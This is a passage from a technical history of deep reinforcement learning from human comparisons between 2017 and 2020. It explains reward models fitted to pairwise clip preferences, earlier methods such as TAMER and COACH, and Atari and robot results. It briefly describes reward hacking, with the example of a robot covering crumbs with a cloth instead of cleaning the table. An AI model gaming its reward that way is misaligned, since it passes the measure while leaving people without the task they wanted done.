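# Deep reinforcement learning from sparse human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

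## Why human judgement was too scarce to train deep reinforcement learning agents

Deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons is a method for training a neural network to act when nobody has a formula for good behaviour. A person looks at two short samples of the network's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to score behaviour from these choices, and the rest of training uses its scores in place of the person's judgement. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method between 2017 and 2020, first on simulated robots and video games and later on written text. Earlier researchers had also trained agents from human judgement, but mostly small agents on small tasks. Deep learning systems need too much practice for a person to judge all of it.

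### Agents, rewards and two test beds

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, might be a program that steers a robot or plays a game. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and responds with an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The agent needs a lot of practice partly because it learns only how much reward followed its action, sometimes many steps later, and not which action was right.

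Before deep learning, designers usually had to reduce an agent's observations to a few well-chosen quantities, such as the position and speed of a car. A deep neural network can work from the raw input instead, as Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2013 and 2015 with agents that played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. But such an agent needs tens of millions of video frames of experience to find a good strategy, according to *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017).

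Atari games and the physics simulator MuJoCo became the field's two standard test beds. The Arcade Learning Environment runs games written for the Atari home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, and the agent picks among a handful of joystick moves. In Pong, it has to knock a ball past an opponent's paddle. In Enduro, it drives a car and overtakes as many others as it can. In Seaquest, it commands a submarine that shoots fish and enemy vessels, picks up divers and must not run out of air. MuJoCo simulates jointed bodies, and the agent sets the forces at the joints. Its standard tasks include making a one-legged Hopper and a Half-Cheetah run to the right, making a four-legged Ant walk without falling over, and moving the tip of an arm to a target.

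Each of these tasks has a built-in score, the true reward, written by its programmers. A researcher can hide that score from the agent, train the agent on human judgement alone, and then use the score to grade the result. This makes performance easy to measure, but it also means that the test tasks, unlike the tasks the method is meant for, have goals that someone had already managed to write down.

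### Goals that resist formulas and demonstrations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and it is far from clear which function would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A designer can write an approximation, but training finds whatever behaviour scores well on it, even if the robot hasn't done the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no crumbs scores as well by throwing a cloth over them as by cleaning the table.

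Some outcomes are hard to score with a number. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) gave an example from medicine in *Programming by Feedback*, where the designer of a numerical reward must put a value on the patient's death. Any value is fairly arbitrary, and the designer can hardly find out how it affects the resulting treatment policy except by trial and error.

Imitation avoids the need to write a formula for the reward. A person performs the task, and the network either copies the person's actions directly or infers a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need somebody who can do the task, and people have no natural way to control a body with four legs and many joints. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) started from the harder case of robot swarms, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole and the expert can neither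 demonstrate it nor say what reward each robot should get. Warnell and colleagues noted that imitation also tends to limit the agent to its teacher's level. In all these cases, a person who cannot do or define the task may still recognise good behaviour.

### 926 hours of play

The obvious way to use human judgement is to replace the reward function with a person who watches the agent and scores what it does. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps, at 15 steps per second of game time. Watching a single run of one agent would therefore take a person about 926 hours, or about 23 working weeks of 40 hours. Researchers also repeat runs, because results vary by chance, and start again whenever they change a setting.

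The agents played 16 copies of a game in parallel and finished in about a day, producing nearly 39 hours of play every hour, so one person could not have kept up. The team estimated that the computing for such a run cost about $25. At the US minimum wage, which they used for their labour costs, watching all 926 hours of play would cost roughly $6,700.

If an agent learns only while its trainer is present, the trainer has to watch all of its play, even when they have no feedback to give. One solution is an agent that learns fast enough to need only fifteen minutes of watching. The alternative is to let the agent practise unwatched, with something to replace the trainer.

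A reward model is a network that substitutes for a human judge. It learns from a limited sample of human judgements to predict the judgement a person would give, then scores millions of further steps without further human input. This works only if its predictions are accurate for behaviour that no person has looked at.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and people are not good at supplying numbers. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent absolute scores. Statisticians have long had a way to get from the one to the other. In the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, every item $i$ has a hidden score $s_i$, and the log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ equal the difference of their scores:

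$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Two items with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

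Arpad Elo's rating system for chess rests on the same idea. In the form now common, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76 games in 100, leaving draws aside. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them. Log-odds also add along a chain of players. If the odds are three to one that A beats B and two to one that B beats C, the model predicts odds of six to one that A beats C, even if A and C have never played each other.

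That economy comes from the strong assumption that one number per item is enough. The model cannot represent a circle of preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In a reward model, the items are pieces of behaviour, and the network computes each score from the behaviour itself, so it can also score pieces that were never compared.

### Earlier work: feedback on actions

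W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced the best-known early system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in 2009. A trainer watches the agent live and signals "good" or "bad". The agent fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent learns quickly because it leaves planning ahead to the trainer, who presumably already considers where an action leads when judging it.

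TAMER worked on problems with few variables. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Stone and colleagues, extended it to raw pixels and is the most interesting contemporary alternative to learning from comparisons. They first used frames from random play to train a network, without human help, to compress two screen images of 160 by 160 pixels into 100 numbers. Only a small network on top of those numbers had to learn from the human trainer. Because people react late, the program applied each signal to what the agent had done between about 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. It also stored and reused every signal, which let it update every 10 steps even though trainers gave feedback only about once every 25.

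Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, after a 10-minute practice session, and gave about 1,000 signals apiece. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and by the end six of the nine played better than their trainers. The original TAMER, which used a linear model, learned nothing useful from the same pixel input with nine other trainers. Conventional deep reinforcement learning does badly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game awards points so rarely.

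So human judgement was not always too scarce to train a deep agent. Warnell and colleagues also pointed out that their method ran on a laptop and needed no simulator during the session, whereas the comparison method of 2017 ran one for some 10 million steps. However, Bowling suits their approach because it has four actions and the pins fall a few seconds after the throw that should be credited. The team tried no other game, citing the difficulty of collecting human data, and Bowling was not among the seven games that Christiano and colleagues used, so the two sets of results do not show which method is better.

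TAMER also assumes that a trainer's rating of an action stays the same as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each move on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script in which its third and last run always took a safe but roundabout path, and only its earlier behaviour differed. Participants rated the first move of that run higher when the path was an improvement. They gave it 9.8 on average if the dog had previously cut across the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout path all along, and −10.8 if it had earlier taken the best path.

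The team's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what to expect from following $\pi$ throughout. As the policy takes up a good action, the advantage of that action shrinks to nothing, much as a trainer stops praising what has become routine. COACH makes an action more or less likely in direct proportion to the feedback. With it a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER managed three of the five and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, though, and the team had built the image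 features by hand.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH, despite the "Convergent" in its name, can end up with sub-optimal behaviour even under advantage feedback, and they proposed a variant that they could prove converges. For Atari, the more immediate obstacle was that COACH learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of experience to learn.

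### Earlier work: comparisons

In principle, a comparison partly avoids the problem of a shifting standard, because the person judges both pieces of behaviour at the same moment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked an expert to choose between two short runs from the same starting point, mostly ten steps long. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what that policy would have done. Their program kept a probability distribution over possible target policies and looked for the pairs of runs where the expert's choice would change that distribution most. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, 50 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of the four tasks, a swinging two-link robot and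 a bicycle, choosing the pairs this way made little difference.

In APRIL, the agent showed an expert a complete attempt at the task, up to 1,000 steps long in Mountain Car, and the expert said whether it was better than the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues described each attempt by the share of time the agent spent in various states and fitted a weight to every state. The program found these states by clustering sensor and motor readings, so Christiano and colleagues' later description of such features as hand-coded is wrong for APRIL. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration.

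Two years later, Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that both approaches, including their own, put a burden on the expert. Short runs are easy to judge, but someone has to know which starting points are worth looking at. Long runs take time to judge and invite mistakes. *Programming by Feedback* therefore included a model of the user's errors. It assumes that the user always answers correctly when the difference in quality exceeds some threshold. Below that threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly to one half. Under Bradley and Terry's model, by contrast, the chance of a mistake never quite reaches zero. The program treats the threshold as unknown and lets it vary from answer to answer, because with a fixed threshold one bad mistake could permanently rule out the user's real preferences.

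No person answered a question in either set of 2012 experiments, so the results are little evidence of how the methods would work with people. Wilson's team used a program that compared the runs with a known good policy. The APRIL team's program picked whichever car reached the top soonest, or whichever simulated patient ended with the least tumour and toxicity. The policies had only 12 to 397 adjustable numbers. Christiano and colleagues combined the short clips from Wilson's method with the basic loop from APRIL, and tried them with deep networks and paid contractors.

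## The 2017 method, step by step

The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in June 2017 trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. Both networks start with random weights, so at first the policy acts at random and the reward model's scores mean nothing. Three processes then improve them together:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
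2. The program cuts pairs of short clips out of the recorded behaviour and sends them to a labeler, who compares them.
3. A training routine refits the reward model to the comparisons, and the policy's next steps receive scores from the updated model.

No process waits for another. To make this work, Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the method, drops any clip that arrives while another is still in the queue, since clips are easy to produce, but it never drops a comparison. The process that trains the policy keeps its own copy of the reward model and receives new weights whenever the model changes.

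The three processes run together so that clips of the policy's new behaviour reach a labeler, whose answers can correct the reward model's scores. Collecting all the comparisons first would be simpler, but a policy that keeps learning also keeps reaching new situations, as Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained in *Learning through human feedback*. If the feedback has stopped by then, the reward model has to extrapolate. When its scores for new situations are too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

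### What the labeler decides

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps). Christiano and colleagues found that very short clips saved little time, because people needed a while to understand the scene. For longer clips, the time to judge grew in proportion to the length. The team tried to pick the shortest length for which this was true.

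A labeler could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The contractors had only brief instructions for each task. They were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw. On Hopper, for instance, they were to choose the robot whose centre moved further right, and to use height to break near ties. Before judging an Atari game, contractors played it themselves for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never played.

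Wilson's team had let both runs in a pair begin from the same situation. The 2017 method did not require a simulator that could jump to any chosen state, so its two clips almost never began from the same situation. One clip might show an agent with more lives left, or on a later level. Contractors had instructions to ignore such differences, and to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. A labeler who follows these instructions judges events, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which earlier actions lead to good ones. TAMER had left that planning to the trainer.

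### A reward for every step

The labeler judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano's team connected the two by treating each clip as an item in Bradley and Terry's model and taking the sum of its predicted rewards as its score. If $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, the probability that the labeler prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

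$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

On Atari, the reward model computes a score from the last four screen images, without using the action. The sum of these scores over a clip gives every step the same weight, which assumes that the labeler does not care when in the clip something happens. The team noted that giving later steps less weight would also have been reasonable.

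Each usable answer enters a database $\mathcal D$ as the two clips plus a pair of numbers, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, which add up to 1. A choice of clip 1 gives $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$. A tie gives one half to each. The program discards "can't tell" answers, so these use up the labeler's time and teach the model nothing. Training then looks for the reward model with the smallest cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit what actually happened:

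$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \big( \mu(1) \ln p + \mu(2) \ln (1 - p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability, from the formula above, that the labeler prefers clip 1, and the sum runs over all the answers in the database.

If the predicted rewards in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, the formula gives clip 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the labeler picks clip 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$, and the update raises the predicted reward of every step in clip 1 and lowers that of every step in clip 2, with a strength equal to the prediction error, $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$. If the labeler picks clip 2, the loss is 1.313 and the update has strength 0.731 in the opposite direction. If the labeler marks a tie, the update moves the two sums towards each other with strength 0.231.

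A single answer doesn't show which moment of the clip the labeler liked. But one network produces all the scores, so whatever the two clips have in common largely cancels out. An event that recurs in the preferred clips, such as the ball passing the opponent's paddle in Pong, gradually gets a high reward of its own.

### Allowing for careless answers

Under this formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. Real labelers sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The team therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips:

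$$\hat P_{\text{adjusted}} = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

The paper describes this adjustment only in words. imitation's *preference comparisons*, a module in a later open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, contains the same formula with an adjustable error rate, which is zero unless the user changes it. In the example above, the adjustment lowers the probability for clip 1 from 0.731 to 0.708. Its effect is much larger when the model is confident:

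| Gap between the summed rewards | Error allowance | Probability for the higher-scoring clip | Loss if the labeler picks it | Loss for a tie | Loss if the labeler picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.813 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.708 | 0.345 | 0.788 | 1.231 |
| 10 | none | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 5.000 | 10.000 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.950 | 0.051 | 1.523 | 2.995 |

The adjusted probability never falls below 0.05, so a single answer adds at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, to the loss. Without this adjustment, one wrong answer on an obvious pair would add as much to the total loss as 32 correct answers at a gap of 1.

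The allowance changes the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, although Rahtz could not see how it would and left it out of the reproduction. When the labeler picks the clip that the model scored lower by 10, the allowance cuts the gradient on each step's predicted reward from about 1 to about 0.0008, so the answer has almost no effect on the model. The drawback is that a correct answer has just as little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

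### Three models in place of one

The policy receives the average reward from an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The models therefore tend to differ only where the labels leave the reward uncertain. The program normalizes each model's output separately before averaging so that the model with the largest outputs doesn't dominate.

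For each model, the team also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37 per cent, from training to test its predictions. This fraction probably comes from the sampling. In $n$ draws with replacement from $n$ items, the chance of missing a particular item is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. With 700 comparisons, each model learns from about 440 different ones.

A neural network can easily memorize so few comparisons. The usual remedy, $\ell_2$ regularization, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Christiano's team adjusted the size of this penalty automatically during training to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorizing, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too heavy. On Atari they also used dropout, which switches off a random part of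 the network at each update. The risk of memorizing was considerable there because the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of the policy, or about 5 million in a run of 50 million steps, drawn repeatedly from at most 3,000 labels.

The networks were small. On the robot tasks, each reward model had two layers of 64 units. A simpler formula would have been enough for these tasks, since the true rewards were all second-degree polynomials, but the team wanted a model that could also learn goals for which nobody had a formula.

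Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the two clips in a pair are equally long. The program therefore shifts the rewards to average zero. It also rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The smaller value let the team keep the learning settings they used with the true Atari reward.

### Choosing which clips to show

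The reward model could already predict the labeler's answer for most pairs of clips, so labeling them would have improved it little. The program therefore drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the labeler would see, had each of the three models predict which clip the labeler would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. According to the conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper, the candidates came from the policy's latest behaviour, where accurate rewards would be needed next.

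The paper does not specify which quantity's variance to measure. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) interprets the rule as using the variance of the models' votes. If a fraction $p$ of the models favours clip 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With three models, this is 0 when they agree and 2/9 when they split two to one, so the rule cannot rank one split pair above another. The imitation library offers this option, the variance of the predicted probabilities, and the variance of the difference between the clips' summed rewards, which is the default.

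Counting the models' votes and measuring the variance of their probabilities can lead to different queries. Suppose the three models put the chance that clip 1 wins at 95, 60 and 55 per cent. All three vote for clip 1, so the vote count shows no disagreement, although one model is nearly certain and the other two are not. For a second pair, they give 53, 52 and 49 per cent. The votes split, although every model rates the pair as almost even and a labeler may well call it a tie. The vote count would select the second pair, and the variance would select the first. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described the queries as those where the system is most uncertain about which clip is better. That description doesn't separate uncertainty from disagreement, since three models can all be unsure without disagreeing.

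The team called the rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that the program should ideally estimate how useful an answer would be before asking for it, as Akrour's team had tried to do in APRIL. Later results were mixed. In early experiments, Rahtz succeeded more often with random pairs, and wondered whether the rule asks too many questions about strange clips and too few about common situations. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), by contrast, used disagreement in all its experiments because it reliably led to the best policies.

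### When to ask

The first comparisons used behavior from an untrained policy. They made up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and numbered 500 on Atari. The Atari reward model was trained on its first labels for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. Otherwise, the policy might have learned bad behavior from meaningless rewards and never recovered.

After that, the program asked less and less often. On Atari the rate of questions after $T$ steps was roughly proportional to

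$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

so that it had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to about a tenth by the end of a run. More than half of the comparisons collected during training therefore fell in its first quarter. The robot tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. The schedule is a compromise. The reward model has to be good early, when it shapes what the policy learns first, but it also needs fresh labels as the policy reaches new situations. With human labelers the team could only approximate it, because contractors did not work at an even pace.

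Late labels are therefore few, and they would have little effect on the reward model if it trained on a large collection. On Atari, the model trained repeatedly on only the latest 3,000 labels. In a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 had dropped out by the end, including all the labels on random play. The risk is that the model stops predicting low reward for some bad early behaviour, since its training data no longer includes examples of it.

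Rahtz's reproduction left out several of these additions. It used one reward model, random pairs, dropout with no adaptive penalty, and a constant rate of questions. It still trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human labels. So the core of the method can work by itself on easy games, but two games, with a time limit added to Enduro to keep the weather from changing, are too few to show that the additions are unnecessary elsewhere.

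### Training a policy on a changing reward

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the predicted reward, but the reward model changes throughout training, so the same behaviour may receive a reward of 0.8 now and 0.3 an hour later. This is a problem for algorithms that store past experience and learn from it many times, such as the one behind the DeepMind Atari agents of 2013 and 2015. The stored rewards come from old versions of the reward model, so the policy would keep learning from outdated predictions.

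Christiano's team chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked in other settings where the reward changes. These methods make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. Both algorithms they chose learn only from fresh experience. On Atari they used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which took five steps in each of 16 copies of the game, updated the policy on those 80 steps and discarded them. A2C still keeps a running estimate of future reward, which goes out of date when the reward model changes, but new experience soon corrects it.

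The researchers trained the robots with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept settings known to work on ordinary tasks and adjusted only the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. TRPO normally relies on its limit on updates to make the policy try enough different actions. That may not be enough when the reward keeps changing, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving won't discover that the reward model now scores another higher.

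Collecting fresh experience takes a lot of simulation. *PEBBLE* (2021), another method for learning from comparisons, reused stored experience and rescored all of it each time the reward model changed, to keep the rewards up to date. This made learning more stable and greatly improved performance. The 2017 team's simulations took little compute, so the team could tolerate wasting experience to keep the method simple.

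### Changes to the tasks

The standard tasks contained hints about their goals besides the true reward, and an agent could have picked these up without any help from the labelers. One hint was the end of an episode, which in many robot tasks comes when the robot falls over. If every step earns some positive reward, whatever the reward is for, the best policy is to stay upright. The documentation for the imitation library points out that on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a reward model only needs to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. One of the eight robot tasks of 2017 was a version of CartPole. The documentation also cites a case in which GAIL, an algorithm for learning from demonstrations, reached a third of an expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

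Christiano and colleagues therefore did not let episodes end early. On the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons, like the rest of the reward. On Atari, the game still restarted after a defeat, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the program that produced synthetic labels applied a penalty at the end of each game. Without this penalty, the agent might have lost little more than the time it took to start over.

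The second hint was the score that Atari games display on screen. A reward model that takes the pixels as input could learn to rely on the score instead of the gameplay. The team covered the score with a black patch in all seven games, and also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. A later collection of test tasks for reward learning, seals, removes episode endings and displayed scores for the same reason.

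The third change removed a penalty from the true reward. The standard robot tasks deduct points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. People can't see torques in a video, so their choices could not have reflected the penalty, and an agent that learned perfectly from those choices would still have lost points. Removing the penalty made the true reward a fairer measure of how well the agent learned what its labelers could see. But a real robot can also waste energy or strain its motors in ways that video doesn't show, and without the penalty, the team did not test how the method handles such problems.

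## What the robots and Atari agents learned in 2017

On the robot tasks, agents that never saw the true reward learned almost as well from 700 comparisons as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and results ranged from a close match in Pong to failure in Qbert. Christiano and colleagues ran each task in three ways. In the first, people compared the clips. In the second, a program immediately picked the clip with the higher true reward. The third was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and the team hoped to come close to its results but didn't expect to beat them.

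The program's answers, or synthetic labels, require no human work and are never wrong, so the team could repeat these runs and vary the number of labels. They also help explain why an agent fails. If it does badly even with synthetic labels, human error can't be the cause, but if it does badly only with human labels, those labels are probably the problem.

### Eight robot tasks

Besides Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Reacher (the arm), the tasks included a two-legged Walker and a Swimmer, which also had to travel to the right. The last two tasks were balancing a single pole and balancing two linked poles on a moving cart. The single-pole task served as a comparison, because earlier work on human feedback had mostly used problems of about that difficulty.

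Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human labels per task and compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels had nearly the same average performance as agents trained on the true reward, but their learning was less stable and their results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

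That last result surprised the team, since the labels contain no information about the goal that the true reward lacks. They suggested that the learned reward may be easier to learn from. Suppose Hopper crouches and then leaps forward. The true reward comes mostly from the leap. But a labeler judges the whole clip, and if crouches often come just before leaps in the preferred clips, the reward model will assign some reward to the crouch as well. The agent then gets a reward earlier, for a step towards the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping, and designers often do it by hand.

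Some independent evidence supports this explanation. Rahtz, who reproduced the method in *learning from human preferences*, noticed that the reward model for Pong seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball. Pong's score changes only when someone wins a point, and the labels came from a program that read that score. But Rahtz formed this impression by watching a graph of predicted rewards, and did not measure whether the small rewards helped the agent. The robot runs also differed in other ways. Agents learning from predicted reward received rescaled rewards and an extra bonus for varied actions, and the team acknowledged that either could have contributed to the gain.

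Human labels were usually a little less useful than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 synthetic ones.

The exception was Ant, where human labels did much better than synthetic ones. The contractors were told to prefer an Ant that was standing upright. If neither was upright, they were to prefer the one whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. This taught the robot to stand before it learned to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

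The researchers had written the order of priorities into the instructions, so this result doesn't necessarily show that people saw something a formula had missed. A program that followed the same order might have done just as well, but the team did not try one.

### Seven Atari games

For Atari, the team collected 5,500 human labels per game, nearly eight times as many as for each robot task. The paper's text also lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels for these games. These numbers appear to be copied by mistake from the robot results, since the discussion that follows covers agents with 3,300 or more synthetic labels.

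| Game | What the contractors were to look for | Synthetic labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships and not getting shot | Equal or close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent and not missing it | Equal or close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, picking up divers, keeping enough air | Close in the end, but slower |
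| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks without falling off or meeting enemies | Close in the end, but slower |
| SpaceInvaders | Shooting enemy ships and not getting shot | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Breaking blocks with the ball and not letting it drop | Never equal, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Passing as many cars as possible and not being passed | Hard to learn from either |

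Human error can't explain the shortfall in SpaceInvaders and Breakout, because synthetic labels have no errors. Some of them are ties, though, which carry less information than a choice between two clips. In games where points are rare, the agent often scores nothing in either clip, so the program labels the pair a tie. Christiano and colleagues reported that ties never made up a large majority of the labels, and that they still help train the reward model as long as they aren't too common.

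On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40 per cent fewer. The team suggested three possible reasons for the shortfall: contractors made mistakes, different contractors on the same run may have applied different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace. The uneven pace matters because the agent keeps changing. If someone makes several hundred comparisons in one sitting, they may judge one stage of the agent's play in great detail, and the next stage may get no labels.

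Qbert is the clearest case of trouble with human labels. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, and each hop can change a block's colour. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, but with human labels it never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and two of his co-authors on the paper wrote that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". The paper reports Breakout scores of 20 and 50, but these come from synthetic labels, so they don't necessarily conflict with the announcement.

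In Enduro, the human labels helped. A car that steers at random almost never overtakes another, so an agent training on the true reward has hardly any reward to learn from. Synthetic labels have the same problem, because they don't distinguish between two clips in which no car is overtaken. A person can see that the car is catching up with traffic in one clip and drifting off the road in the other. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and their agent did better than the team's agent trained on the true reward with A3C. It roughly matched DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari algorithm.

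Leike and colleagues called the Enduro result superhuman, but the paper compares it only with other algorithms. Still, the Enduro result is better evidence for the value of human judgement than the Ant result. The instructions for Enduro mentioned only passing and being passed, so the labelers themselves seem to have chosen to reward getting closer to the next car.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, included animations of the agents playing, with a bar showing how much approval each agent predicted from a human judge. According to OpenAI, the bars suggested that the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong, and to recover from crashes in Enduro. These are selected examples, so they give little evidence of how often the agents behaved this way.

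### Behaviours without a built-in score

The method is meant for goals that have no reward function, so the team also tried three of those, with the same settings as before:

- Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It landed upright and then did another.
- Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
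- The Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

The third case shows most directly that the labels determined the goal, because the game's own score rewards the opposite behaviour. The trouble with the background suggests that the reward model had partly learned what the scene looked like when the agent did well. Rahtz proposed randomising the image colours during training so that the model would not rely on them, but did not test this.

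Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for these behaviours. For the backflip, though, OpenAI's announcement contained one, which staff had written in two hours:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b).$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed at which the robot rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $b$ is the speed at which it slides backwards, and $p$ is the sum, over the three joints, of the force the agent applies times the joint's speed. The formula mostly rewards spinning, and rewards it more when the robot is high up and moving strongly. It worked, but OpenAI found its backflip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. So the comparisons saved about an hour and gave a better-looking result on a task that a formula could also handle. This is a weaker claim than the paper's, but someone who couldn't write such a formula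 could also have made the comparisons.

None of these behaviours had a score, so the evidence is videos and descriptions from the authors, who also made the comparisons. The experiments show that people who know exactly what behaviour they want, and how the method works, can train an agent to do it with about a thousand comparisons.

### Removing parts of the method

The team removed parts of the method one at a time and trained again to see which ones mattered. These experiments, called ablations, used 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. The team averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and usually three for Atari.

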